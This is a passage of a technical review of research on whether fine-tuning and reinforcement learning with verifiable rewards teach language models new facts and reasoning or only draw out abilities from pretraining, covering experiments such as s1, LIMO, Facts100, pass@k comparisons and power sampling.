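With the better recipe, a handful of worked examples no longer matches the gain from fine-tuning, at least for a weak base model. Stronger base models again come closer to their fine-tuned scores. LLaMA 33B scored 35.6% with worked examples and 54.6% after fine-tuning, but the prompted base model reached 53.1% when researchers sampled 100 answers and took the most common one. The same procedure raised LLaMA 7B only from 11.0% to 18.1%, far below its fine-tuned score of 35.9%.

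### More ability or more reliable answers

A model that solves a problem once in fifty attempts will usually fail it on a test that allows only one attempt. In *Common 7B Language Models Already Possess Strong Math Capabilities*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 7,500 examples, then sampled 256 answers to each problem to find these occasional successes.

| Test | Typical single answer correct | At least one of 256 correct |
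|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 49.5% | 97.7% |
| MATH (competition problems) | 7.9% | 72.0% |

Li and colleagues then had GPT-4 Turbo write new problems and solutions, which increased the training set to 960,000 examples for GSM8K and 480,000 for MATH. Single-answer accuracy reached 82.6% on GSM8K and 40.6% on MATH and was still rising. The share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts barely changed. They conclude that the extra data made the model more reliable but not more capable.

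They explain the gain with a simple model. If a problem takes s steps and the model gets each one right with the same probability, then

$$\text{accuracy}=(\text{step accuracy})^{s}$$

They estimate that step accuracy rose from 78.9% with 7,500 examples to 94.2% with 960,000. On a four-step problem, that would raise the chance of a correct answer from 39% to 79%. Small improvements in reliability at each step therefore produce a large rise in the score, even if the model could already perform every step. They also found that calculation errors fell faster than reasoning errors, which fits poorly with the idea that extra data mainly improves reasoning.

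This is good evidence that scaling up from 7,500 examples mostly elicits ability the model already has, but it has two weaknesses. First, the 256 answers came from a model that had already been trained on 7,500 problems. Li and colleagues justify this by citing earlier work that fine-tuning does not add capability, which is close to assuming the hypothesis. Second, GSM8K answers are usually small whole numbers, so in 256 attempts a model may sometimes reach the right one by faulty reasoning. Luck is less likely to explain most of the 72% on MATH, though it could explain some of it.

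A model can also improve by training on its own answers. Yuan and colleagues sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a fine-tuned model. They discarded those with a wrong answer or wrong arithmetic, then kept one for each distinct set of equations, about five per problem. Adding these to the original solutions when fine-tuning the Llama-2 7B base model raised its score from 41.6% to 47.5%. No stronger model supplied the new solutions, so this gain is elicitation in Li and Liu's sense. LLaMA 33B did not improve with the same method, apparently because its correct solutions were too similar.

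Transfer between kinds of mathematics is harder to explain as pure elicitation. Li and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of Llama-2 70B on a Hungarian secondary-school exam. The version trained on 480,000 problems in the style of GSM8K scored 22%, while the one trained on the same number in the style of MATH scored 59%. If fine-tuning only elicited a general ability to do mathematics, the type of problem shouldn't matter so much. Either the model learned something from the harder MATH-style problems, or it has many separate abilities that each require their own training.

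### Newer models and repeated examples

Scaling studies usually increase the number of different examples and the amount of training together. Raghavendra and colleagues made three passes through every training set, so their model received about 150 weight updates with 100 examples and about 1,400 with 7,500. Some of the benefit they attribute to more data may come from more training.

Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, separated the two with newer base models. Every run in the table below used 51,200 updates, and only the balance between new and repeated examples changed. The examples were long worked solutions and answers from stronger models. The scores are averages of results on two years of AIME and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

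| Different examples × passes | Olmo3-7B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51,200 × 1 | 17.2% | 15.0% | 8.4% |
| 6,400 × 8 | 36.5% | 33.4% | 29.1% |
| 3,200 × 16 | 38.5% | 37.6% | 25.7% |
| 400 × 128 | 38.4% | 30.4% | 12.4% |

Olmo3-7B did as well with 400 examples as with 3,200, and more than twice as well as with 51,200 examples seen once. This is some of the best recent evidence, on hard problems with checkable answers, for the claim that a few examples are enough. However, the Qwen models needed more than 400 examples, and Olmo3's result may be partly due to its mid-training, which included instruction data and written-out reasoning.

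Much of the improvement came from the model learning to finish its answers within the 30,000-token limit, since a response that is cut off has no final answer. Olmo3-7B finished 24% of its answers after one pass and 89% after 32 passes.

The solutions didn't even have to be correct. Kopiczko and colleagues trained one copy of Olmo3-7B on 400 solutions with right final answers and another on 400 with wrong ones. The copy trained on wrong solutions scored higher on AIME 2024 (40.0% against 37.3%) and GPQA (29.3% against 23.4%), and about the same on AIME 2025. If the model had been learning mathematics from the solutions, the wrong ones should have clearly lowered its scores. However, the wrong solutions may have come from harder problems, and a solution with a wrong final answer can still contain many good steps.

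Another of their experiments supports the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned a model on either 400 or 1,600 solutions from each of two teacher models, making 16 passes over the data each time. With a weak teacher of 0.6 billion parameters, the larger set made almost no difference (20.6% against 20.8%). With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, it raised the average score from 26.1% to 35.5%. If the examples only prompted the model to reason at length, the better teacher's extra examples shouldn't have helped so much more. This suggests the model was also learning from what the stronger teacher wrote.

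Researchers still haven't settled how much of reasoning fine-tuning is elicitation. A survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (October 2026), describes it as both "eliciting and enhancing" reasoning. Developers continue to use very large fine-tuning sets. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes a scaling study that fine-tuned a mathematics-trained Qwen model on between 36,000 and 2.2 million examples. The study varied the number of problems separately from the number of solutions per problem, which most earlier studies had not done.

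### Lambert's criticism

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, rejects the hypothesis but accepts much of the reasoning behind it. He compares post-training to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts the year with a new chassis and engine, which correspond to the base model, and then gains most of its speed by improving the aerodynamics. He gives the example of OLMoE Instruct, whose average score his team raised from 35 to 48 while leaving most of its pretraining unchanged.

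Lambert objects mainly to the word "superficial". He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and improve its results on chat tests such as AlpacaEval and MT-Bench. But he says these gains don't always carry over to harder tasks, which is why Meta would not train its chat models on the LIMA data alone. *Llama 2* does credit a small, clean dataset with much of its success in fine-tuning, but that dataset had 27,540 examples, and more than a million human comparisons between replies followed it. Lambert also sees style as a layer on top of deeper behaviour, such as long chains of thought.

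Lambert considers the counterargument that very large fine-tuning sets keep improving mathematics scores. With OpenMathInstruct 2, for example, scores improved with up to 14.3 million examples. He replies that most of the improvement comes early in training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems can raise scores much further. He reads Raghavendra and colleagues as showing that post-training can teach new skills, but adds that it is very hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and "often safer to assume" that it appeared in pretraining.

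Lambert's elicitation view is a sensible working rule for developers, since the sampling experiments show that a model can have much more ability than a single answer reveals. But it is too easy to defend as a theory, because almost any improvement can count as a latent ability. Lambert also counts mid-training as part of post-training, so his version of elicitation includes data that other writers would assign to the base model.

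The scaling curves are similarly ambiguous as evidence against the hypothesis. A curve that keeps rising shows that more data helps, but not that a thousand examples are too few, because that depends on how good the model has to be. Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this point in reply to critics of the hypothesis, and ask anyone testing it to specify a target score first.

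## Whether fine-tuning can add and use new facts

News is better than mathematics for testing whether fine-tuning adds anything new, because a model can't have stored an event that happened after its pretraining data ends. Raghavendra and colleagues built a dataset, Facts100, from 100 events that happened after March 2023, the cutoff of the Llama-3 8B base model.

Each event has two questions. For example, one event is that Miley Cyrus's "Flowers" was Spotify's most streamed song of 2023. The direct question is which artist had the most streamed song, and the two-step question is who that artist's father is. To answer the second, the model has to combine the new fact with an old one, that Miley Cyrus is Billy Ray Cyrus's daughter.

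They tested the base model and a copy first trained on their multi-step questions to recall relevant facts and reason in steps. Those questions contained no news from after the cutoff. They then gave each model the events either by fine-tuning it on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the reply, or by putting the relevant event in the prompt.

| Correct answers out of 100 | Base, direct | Base, two-step | Reasoning copy, direct | Reasoning copy, two-step |
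|---|---|---|---|---|
| No events supplied | 8 | 12 | 32 | 27 |
| After training on the events | 65 | 37 | 81 | 55 |
| With the event in the prompt | 49 | 34 | 86 | 71 |

The direct scores after training are weak evidence that the models stored facts, because the test reused the training questions and a model could pass by memorising each question with its answer. Even so, the base model failed 35 of them. The two-step questions were not in the training data, so the base model's rise from 12 to 37 on them is better evidence that it stored some of the events in a form it could use.

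Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that reasoning training helps a model both absorb new facts and use them. The evidence that it helps a model use facts is strongest when those facts are in the prompt. On two-step questions, the model with reasoning training led the other by 15 points before training on the new events and by 18 after, so both gained about equally from that training. With the event in the prompt, the lead grew to 37 points. Each score has a margin of error of up to ten points, but an increase that large is probably real.

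The reasoning copy had an early lead even though neither model should have known the events. Some answers were guessable ("Flowers" came out in January 2023), and the base model may have guessed less often because nobody had trained it to answer questions. The grader also marked a reply wrong if it only discussed the subject. Fine-tuning the base model on LIMA's general assistant examples raised its two-step score from 34 to 48 when the event was in the prompt, so part of the reasoning copy's advantage was that it answered the questions.

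The Facts100 results refute Raghavendra and colleagues' stronger wording of the pretraining claim, but a hundred news items are too few to contradict the original claim that a model's knowledge is learned "almost entirely" during pretraining.

### Known and unknown facts

A larger experiment shows how slowly models learn new facts and what harm this can do. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned PaLM 2-S, a Google base model, on about 6,000 short factual questions. They first sorted the questions by what the model already knew. To do this, they put each question in ten prompts with different worked examples, and took one greedy answer and 16 sampled answers from each prompt.

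| Category | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Greedy answer always right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| Maybe known | Greedy answer sometimes right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| Weakly known | Only sampled answers ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

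A few of the "unknown" labels are probably wrong, since a model can store a fact that it doesn't produce even in a thousand attempts. Most of the labels look right, because after fine-tuning on other facts the model correctly answered at most 3.2% of the unknown test questions.

The model learned known examples quickly and unknown ones much more slowly. Its accuracy on test questions peaked after five to ten passes through the data, when it had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned them all, but its test accuracy had dropped, from 43.0% to 38.8% when half the training set was unknown. None of the test facts appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model was now missing questions it could have answered from what it learned in pretraining.

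The damage was close to linear in the number of unknown examples learned:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

Here |D| is the size of the training set, and each N is the number of examples of that kind the model has learned so far. If half the examples in the set are unknown, learning all of them raises the last fraction from 0 to 0.5 and lowers predicted accuracy by 4.15 points, compared with an observed drop of 4.2.

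Stopping early avoided most of this, as did removing the unknown examples. The team also tried replacing the answers in those examples with "I don't know". The model then answered only 58.7% of the test questions but got 61.8% of those right. It therefore answered 36% of all the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, compared with 43% and 57% for the ordinary model at its best. The developers of Llama 3 similarly kept their fine-tuning examples consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

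More fine-tuning data can also make factual recall worse. In *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned on 1,920 examples did up to 14% worse on factual questions than models fine-tuned on 240. Up to 90% of the weight changes did not improve the models' knowledge.

The results so far favour the hypothesis, but Gekhman and colleagues also found that accuracy depends on which facts are used for fine-tuning. Training only on highly known facts gave 40.5% accuracy on the full test, while training only on maybe-known facts gave 43.6%. The second model did better on other maybe-known facts (69.9% against 60.1%) and about equally well on highly known ones. The two training sets had the same format and size, so format can't explain the difference. The researchers conclude that most knowledge comes from pretraining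 but that fine-tuning teaches more than style. Their conclusion seems right, especially as every score required an exact match with the correct answer.

### Why new facts damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues suspected that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to answer without grounds. In support, they found that training on some kinds of unknown fact, such as where places are, also lowered accuracy on other kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation. But they tested only one model, and a later study suggests a different cause.

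Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, repeated the experiment on Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. They also tried training only some of the weights. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers process each token separately and seem to hold much of a model's factual knowledge. These are the results for the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B.

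| Weights trained | New facts learned | Accuracy on other known facts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.6% | 78.0% |
| Feed-forward layers only | 94.1% | 78.2% |
| Attention layers only | 1.0% | 93.1% |
| All, with no unknown facts in the data | – | 95.8% |

Fine-tuning can therefore add thousands of facts, but doing so has a downside. The attention-only model learned how to answer the questions while learning almost no new facts, so learning the format is largely separable from learning the facts. This fits the hypothesis's distinction between format and knowledge, but ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights, can change both.

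To find out what causes the damage, they taught the model which countries invented places were in. Some places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena" from Bergamo and Pasadena, and others had random codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds perfectly. Training on a million name-like places lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, while training on the same number of codes lowered it by no more than four. This suggests that the damage doesn't come from a habit of answering without grounds, since training on the codes should have produced that habit just as well.

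Kaplan and colleagues explain the difference by treating the model as a memory that links each subject to an answer. When the model learns that new subject j has answer a, the score of an answer y for an old subject h changes by

$$\Delta s_y(h)=\eta\,\langle u_y,\,u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,k_h\rangle$$

Here η is the learning rate, k is the model's internal representation of a subject, u is the direction in the model's output that favours an answer, and ū is the average of u under the model's current prediction. The first product measures how strongly the fine-tuning example pushes the model towards y, and the second measures how much the representations of the two subjects overlap.

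In an invented example, a model asked where Milan is scores Italy 3 points above Greece, and learning "Bergadena is in Greece" raises Greece's score for Milan by 5 points times the overlap. If the overlap is 0.7, Greece gains 3.5 points and overtakes Italy, but if it is 0.4, Greece gains only 2 and the model still answers correctly. In an actual test with 10,000 places and four degrees of resemblance to real names, forgetting rose steadily with the overlap, from 2.1 to 10.3 points.

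This is strong evidence about the relation between places and countries, the only one the experiment covered. The original study had also found errors on unrelated questions, and this experiment doesn't rule out that a habit of guessing contributes to them.

The losses are mostly avoidable. Kaplan and colleagues briefly trained the model on known facts, saved a copy, and then penalised divergence from that copy's predictions while teaching the new facts. Accuracy on other known facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned nearly as many new facts as without the penalty. They also fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 ordinary assistant examples from Alpaca. Accuracy on a set of factual questions fell from 82.0% to 79.5% with normal training but rose to 85.2% with the penalty. Assistant training can thus make a model better or worse at recalling facts than its base version,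 depending on how carefully the developer does it.

### Stored facts that a question can't reach

Raghavendra and colleagues' base model got 37 of the two-step questions right when they trained it on the events as questions with answers, and 16 when they trained it on them as plain statements.

The models that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on a single biography per person are a more extreme case. They could recite the biographies but rarely answered questions about them correctly. Most of their correct answers were probably birth dates, which they got right 33% of the time. The birth date always came straight after the person's name, so the models could learn to link the two directly.

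Varying the biographies solved the problem. When only some people, whom Allen-Zhu and Li call celebrities, had varied biographies, accuracy also rose significantly for the rest. The model had apparently learned a better way to store facts about people in general. Mixing questions about half of the people into the pretraining data, instead of saving them for fine-tuning, also helped. It raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person.

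The order of training matters for fine-tuning too. In *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) trained two copies of a small model on the capitals of 1,000 invented countries, one using only statements ("The capital of A is B") and the other using five forms of each fact, including a question and a command. Both copies then learned 1,000 new capitals from statements alone.

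Both copies could complete "The capital of X is" for more than 99% of the new countries they were tested on. Given "- Capital of X:", a layout that neither had seen, the first copy was never right and the second was right 97.7% of the time. Training the first copy four times as long on the new facts didn't help. In a related test, a model trained only on statements scored 0.2% when the prompt ended in a colon and 81.4% when it ended in "is", so the low score didn't mean that the model had learned nothing.

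The earlier practice helped even when its facts were wrong. Copies that had practised on incorrect capitals later answered 63.9% of the new questions correctly in the unfamiliar layout, and copies that had practised on currencies answered 90.0%. This is good evidence that a model can learn how to answer separately from what the answer is. The skill was narrow, though. The better copy reached only 16.5% with "X's capital is", which shares little wording with any of the practice forms.

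Today's large models seem to get facts wrong more often because they fail to recall them than because they never stored them. Calderon and colleagues attribute more than 70% of GPT-5.2's factual errors to failures of recall, and an even larger share of the errors in stronger models.

### Lower scores without erased knowledge

Alignment training sometimes lowers a model's score on knowledge tests. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) reports that fine-tuning LLaMA 13B on Self-Instruct, a set of examples generated by the base version of GPT-3, cut its MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25. Lin and colleagues cite this drop as a sign that alignment tuning makes models forget.

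Self-Instruct was an exception. The other 11 datasets in the same experiment all raised the model's MMLU score, by as much as eight points. The paper attributes the Self-Instruct result to poor data quality. Another dataset, SuperNI, raised MMLU from 42.3 to 49.7 but cut the score on a set of difficult reasoning tasks from 39.3 to 4.5. The training more likely changed how the model answers, in a way that helped with multiple-choice questions but hurt on a test that relies on written-out steps, since one dataset is unlikely to have both taught the model a lot of exam knowledge and erased nearly all of its reasoning ability.

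Answer length can have the same effect. When Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026) taught assistant models new facts in *InstructReplay*, the models' scores on five general benchmarks fell by an average of 28.1 points. Their replies shrank to half their former length or less, and replies whose length changed more were wrong more often. When training also kept the models close to their own earlier answers to general instructions, scores fell by only 2.4 points, and the models learned the new facts just as well.

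A more direct test is how easily the lost answers come back. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) pretrained a model on 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of training on the new people, its accuracy on questions about the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

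They then retrained it briefly on questions about half of the original facts and tested it on the other half. If the model had lost the facts in the second half, practising the first half couldn't have restored them. Accuracy returned to nearly 100% when they did this 150 steps into the new training, and to 96% when they did it at the end. The model therefore still held almost all of the facts it seemed to have forgotten, but had lost access to them. This is the best evidence that a low score after fine-tuning needn't mean the knowledge was erased, although the model was small and its facts were artificially tidy.

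The remaining few per cent may be a real loss. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that one model's recall of old facts collapsed, partly recovered as training continued on new facts alone, and then slowly and permanently declined. They trace the collapse to the representations of all the old facts shifting in the same direction, towards the new answers. This shift disrupts recall of the old facts but mostly preserves the differences between them, and it reverses once the model has learned the new facts. The permanent loss comes from smaller changes to the representations of individual facts, which keep accumulating. The amount of each kind of loss depends on the new data, so recall measured at a single point in training can't distinguish them.

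### Inside the model before and after post-training

Researchers can also look for a fact inside both versions of a model. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, compared the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B with fine-tuned and fully post-trained versions, using a technique called causal tracing:

1. Give the model a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", ask whether it is true, and record the hidden state at every layer and token.
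2. Do the same with a false statement that differs in one word, such as "The city of Seattle is in France".
3. Run the false statement again, but replace one of its hidden states with the matching one from the true statement.
4. Measure how far this moves the model's answer from "false" towards "true".

If replacing a state has a large effect, the model is using knowledge about the statement at that point. Repeating this for every layer and token gives a map of where the model uses this knowledge. For Llama 3.1 8B, the maps from before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 to 1.00 on all seven sets of statements, including one drawn from the fine-tuning data.

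These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and two maps that are mostly zeros in the same places will correlate strongly. The maps also show where a model uses a fact, not which facts it has, so two models that know different facts could have similar maps. The maps are good evidence that post-training doesn't reorganise how a model looks up simple facts, but they can't show that it adds no new facts.

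Moving hidden states between the two models is more informative. States from the base model nearly always worked in the post-trained one, while states from the post-trained model often failed in the base model. Post-training had kept the old representations and added new ones that the base model couldn't use. This is a bigger change than "superficial" suggests, though we can't tell from it whether the new representations contain new facts or new ways of expressing old ones.

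Du and colleagues found a similar contrast between truth and refusal. They took the difference between the average hidden states for true and false statements, which gives a direction that represents truth inside the model. When applied to the post-trained model, a classifier built from the base model's truth direction identified true statements about cities 95.9% of the time, slightly better than one built from the post-trained model's own direction (94.7%).

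Post-training did change the direction for refusing requests. Removing the post-trained model's refusal direction cut its refusals of harmful requests from 98% to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction only cut them to 95%. In these models, post-training largely rebuilt the mechanism for refusing requests but left the representation of truth almost unchanged, which is close to what the pretraining claim predicts for simple facts.

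## Whether reasoning training goes beyond the base model

A model that learned its facts in pretraining could still learn to reason with them later. Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and they solve far more competition problems on the first attempt than their base models do. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning training creates this ability or gets the model to use one it already had.

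### A thousand worked solutions

In early 2025, two groups tried LIMA's recipe on competition mathematics. Each fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on a small set of hard problems with long worked solutions.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,000 questions, had Google's Gemini write a chain of thought and an answer for each, and then selected 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety. Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, filtered tens of millions of problems down to 817. They gathered solutions from people, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 and other models, and preferred those that explained the hard steps and kept checking intermediate results.

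| Test | Before s1 training | After | Before LIMO training | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7% | 50.0% | 16.5% | 57.1% |
| MATH500 | 84.0% | 92.6% | 79.4% | 94.8% |
| GPQA | 49.0% | 56.6% | 48.0% | 66.7% |

s1 and LIMO started from the same model, so their AIME scores before reasoning training probably differ because of how they sampled answers. s1 used one greedy answer to each problem, while LIMO averaged over 16 random ones. The test has only 30 problems, and s1's gain is a rise from 8 correct answers to 15.

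Making s1 think for longer also raised its score. When the model was about to stop, the researchers blocked the marker that ends its thinking and added the word "Wait". In one case the model had counted two r's in "raspberry", and after "Wait" it reread the question and found the third. With this method, s1 solved 17 of the AIME problems. The word "Wait" contains no mathematics, so the extra correct answers must have come from what the model could already do.

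Muennighoff and colleagues explain their results with the superficial alignment hypothesis. They suggest that the model saw a great deal of reasoning in pretraining and that fine-tuning "just activates it". *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) likewise treats s1 as showing that reasoning is latent in the pretrained weights. A grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 training solutions correct, which supports this explanation. Similarly, Kopiczko and colleagues later got good results by training on solutions that were all wrong.

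The evidence that a thousand examples are enough is weaker. Training on all 59,000 questions gave 53.3% on AIME, against 50.0% for the chosen 1,000, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −13 to +20 points. A test this small could easily miss a real benefit from more data. A Qwen model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples scored 72.6%.

The most common objection is that Qwen2.5 had already seen an unusual amount of mathematics. The best evidence for this comes from Ye and colleagues themselves, who fine-tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model with the same size and architecture, on the same 817 examples. It reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. They credit the difference to Qwen2.5's better pretraining data, especially in mathematics and code. This supports the claim that the ability comes from pretraining, but it limits the claim that a few examples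 are enough to models already trained heavily on the subject.

Both experiments also started from assistants rather than base models. Developers had already post-trained these assistants, possibly on a lot of mathematics, so neither experiment can separate what the models learned in pretraining from what they learned later. Many of the example solutions came from stronger models, so training on them may have taught new methods as well as activating existing ones.

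### Learning from one's own attempts

RLVR avoids the last problem because the model learns only from its own attempts, with no teacher to copy. A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), works as follows:

1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each solution a reward r of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. Each solution gets a score that compares its reward with the rest of the group.
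4. Training makes the solutions with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

The score of solution i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If two of the eight solutions are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right solution scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem.

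*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that the problems that most need a new way of reasoning provide no training signal. For example, a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has only an 8% chance of solving it at least once in a group of eight. This is a good reason to expect RLVR to stay close to what the base model can do.

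### One attempt and 256 attempts

To find out what a model can do at all, researchers let it try each problem many times. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has one easy problem, which the base model solves in 20% of attempts, and one hard problem, which it solves in 1%. Suppose also that after RLVR, the model solves the easy problem in 90% of attempts and never solves the hard one.

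| Average over both problems | k = 1 | k = 8 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.5% | 45% | 96% |
| After RLVR | 45% | 50% | 50% |

The trained model scores over four times as high as the base model on a single attempt, but with 256 attempts the base model scores nearly twice as high. Both scores are valid. The first column measures how well a model does in one attempt, and the last measures how many problems it can solve at least once in 256 attempts.

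In practice, researchers don't know p. They draw n answers, count the c correct ones, and work out how often a random group of k would contain at least one of them:

$$\text{pass@}k\approx 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to models of 7 to 32 billion parameters in mathematics, code and problems with images. With one attempt per problem, the RLVR models solved more problems than their base models. As k rose into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more problems than its trained version at k = 128.

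They also ran the training themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tested Qwen2.5-7B on 821 others.

| Training steps | One attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After reasoning training, single-attempt accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems the model could solve at all fell by five percentage points. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. A version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

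The evidence here that RLVR doesn't expand the range of problems a model can solve is stronger than the evidence that it narrows that range. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms, the trained models scored between 67.0% and 69.7% with 256 attempts per problem, compared with 69.1% for the base model. On MATH500, all six scored slightly above the base model's 96.2%. Any narrowing seems to depend on the algorithm and the length of training.

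They also checked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. The base model gave those solutions probabilities about as high as those of its own most typical answers. This is what we would expect if training elicits abilities the base model already has, although the check covered only two problems.

By contrast, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, beat its base model at every value of k. LIMO and s1 also used solutions from stronger models, so their training may have extended what their base models could do, even though their developers describe it as activating abilities those models already had.

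### Right answers by luck

A correct final answer among hundreds of attempts may be a lucky guess. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right once in a thousand attempts on average. With 256 attempts per problem, it would get the right answer at least once on about 23% of problems. With 1,024 attempts, the number Yue and colleagues drew for AIME, it would do so on about 64%, or about 19 problems out of 30.

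A real model guesses unevenly. It repeats some wrong answers, which wastes attempts, but it also favours plausible numbers, which improves its chances. Lucky guesses probably help the base model more, because its wrong answers vary more. A trained model that gives the same wrong answer 256 times gains nothing from the extra attempts. The curves could therefore cross even if the base model didn't understand any more of the problems than the trained model.

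Yue and colleagues checked whether correct answers came from sound reasoning. They read the base model's solutions to 25 GSM8K problems that it solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, and found sound reasoning at least once for 24 of them. On AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the seven hardest remaining problems that it solved, they found sound reasoning for five, found none for one, and couldn't decide on the other. For the trained model, they found sound reasoning for four of six problems.

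One of the AIME solutions they print as correct shows how hard this is to judge. In a town of 900 people, everyone owns candy hearts, 195 own a diamond ring, 367 own golf clubs and 562 own a garden spade. The problem says that 437 people own exactly two of these things and 234 own exactly three, and asks how many own all four. After two failed attempts within the same answer, the base model set up the right equation and reached the right number, 73. But it added the four groups of owners to get 1,924 instead of 2,024, and calculated the overlaps as 805 instead of 905. Both totals were 100 too low, and the model subtracted one from the other, so the errors cancelled out and the correct answer was partly luck.

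Code is a much better test, since a program almost never passes a full set of unit tests by luck. There too, the base model overtook the trained model at large k. In one run of about 50 programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, with 19 solved by both. The base models' success at large k is therefore fairly likely to be mostly real ability. For AIME alone, the pass@1024 figure is weak evidence unless someone has read the solutions.

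### Better sampling from the base model

If RLVR only makes a base model's better answers more frequent, a cleverer way of sampling might do the same without any training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this. They sampled whole solutions x in proportion to the base model's probability raised to a power:

$$\pi(x)\propto p(x)^{\alpha},\qquad \alpha=4$$

Raising the probabilities of whole solutions to a power makes likely solutions much more likely relative to unlikely ones. Lowering the temperature does something similar one token at a time, and the two methods can favor opposite choices.

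Suppose a solution can start in two ways. The first start leads to one solution with a probability of 0.4, and the second leads to three solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. Low-temperature sampling raises the total probability of each start to the fourth power, which gives weights of 0.4⁴ and 0.6⁴, so it picks the first start 16% of the time. Power sampling raises the probability of each complete solution to the fourth power before adding them up, which gives weights of 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so it picks the first start 84% of the time. Power sampling is therefore less likely to choose a start that is probable overall but leads only to improbable solutions.

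No one can list every possible solution, so Karan and Du use an approximation. The model writes 192 tokens, then goes back to a random point and rewrites everything after it. The method usually keeps the rewrite if it is more probable than the original, and only occasionally if it isn't. It repeats this ten times before moving on to the next 192 tokens, and it never uses the correct answer.

| Share correct, one answer | MATH500 | HumanEval (code) | GPQA |
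|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B base | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| RLVR on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling closed 87% of the gap on MATH500, and lowering the temperature alone closed two thirds of it. Power sampling also kept the answers varied, so it did better than the RLVR model when given many attempts. These results are strong evidence that, for this model and these tests, RLVR mainly changed how often the model produced good solutions.

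Power sampling used about nine times as many tokens per answer, though newer versions reduce this. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports similar accuracy at 7 to 40 times the speed. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) saves computation by rewriting only where the base model is uncertain, because power sampling changes little elsewhere. This matches the token-by-token comparisons, in which RLVR also changed only a small share of tokens.

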